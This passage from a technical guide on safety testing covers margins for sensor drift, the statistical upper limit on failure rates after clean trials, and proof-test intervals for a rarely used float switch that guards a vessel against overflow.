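The tester should also repeat the fault tests with each sensor at the edge of its permitted error. The NRC expects instrument drift in reactors to delay a safety action in many cases. If the cell's scale reads half a litre low, the monitor orders the pump to stop 15 seconds late. With the normal 14-second response, the pump stops 29 seconds after the level passes 19 litres, one second before the vessel overflows. With this error, the design fails the jammed-pump test, so the designer would have to lower the stop point to 18.5 litres.

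### What a run without failures can show

If each trial has probability p of failure, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n clean trials, 3/n is therefore a 95% upper limit on the failure rate, because if the true rate were higher, n trials would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this rule to surgeons for n above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*.

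| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 58 | About 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 21,000 | 0.014% |

The lunar rover had 58 full runs and 21,000 quick trials. The larger number of quick trials gives a much lower limit, but that limit applies only to a simplified world in which every reading is correct.

The limit also depends on counting only the trials in which the failure could occur. If the cell completes 300 clean runs, but the model requests heat with too little liquid in only 40 of them, the limit for wrongly approving such a request is 3/40, or 7.5%, not 1%. Repeating one scripted test 300 times adds little, because the trials aren't independent samples of the conditions the cell will meet. The tester should vary the starting level, the timing and the order of commands. If a test fails and the designer changes the monitor, the count has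 to start again.

It is impractical to show very low failure rates this way. To support a claim that at most 1 in 100,000 feeds will overflow, the tester would need 300,000 feeds without an overflow. At 3 minutes each, that is over 20 months of continuous pumping, not counting the time to drain the vessel. The designer therefore has to combine shorter tests with evidence about how often each part fails.

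### Proof tests for sensors that rarely act

The float switch near the rim may go years without stopping the pump, so it could fail without anyone noticing, like the inoperative switch at Buncefield. A proof test is a periodic check for such hidden failures. If they occur at a rate λ and the tests are a time T apart, the switch is out of action for an average fraction of the time of about

λT/2

This is because a failure happens, on average, halfway between two tests, so it stays hidden for T/2. The formula assumes that λT is small, the test finds every failure, and repairs are quick.

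Suppose the switch fails once in 20 years, so λ is 0.05 a year. With an annual test, the switch is out of action 2.5% of the time. The earlier calculation of common-cause failure assumed 1%, which requires a test about every five months (0.4 years). Even then, the chance that it has failed rises to about 2% just before each test.

A test that checks only some of the parts helps less than its frequency suggests. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* describes a valve with 0.016 dangerous failures a year and a full test every four years, giving an average unavailability of 3.2%. Adding a partial test every three months, which finds failures that occur at a rate of 0.009 a year, reduces the unavailability to 1.5%. But even hourly partial tests would leave it at 1.4%, because the other failures would stay hidden until the next full test.

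In the cell, a test button could check the float switch's contact and wiring but miss a float stuck in residue. Lifting the float by hand could free it and hide the problem. Filling the vessel with water until the float rises is a better test, provided the monitor doesn't stop the pump first. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* warns that a poor test method can miss failures in redundant channels, and that some parts can't be tested while the plant is running and some can't be tested without destroying them.

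Tests also have to be much more frequent than real demands on the switch. HSE's rule of thumb is that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be far below 1. With a five-month interval, a level that reaches the upper switch once in ten years gives 0.04, which is acceptable. If the level reaches the switch every month, there will be about five demands between tests, and an overflow will probably be the first sign that the switch has failed.
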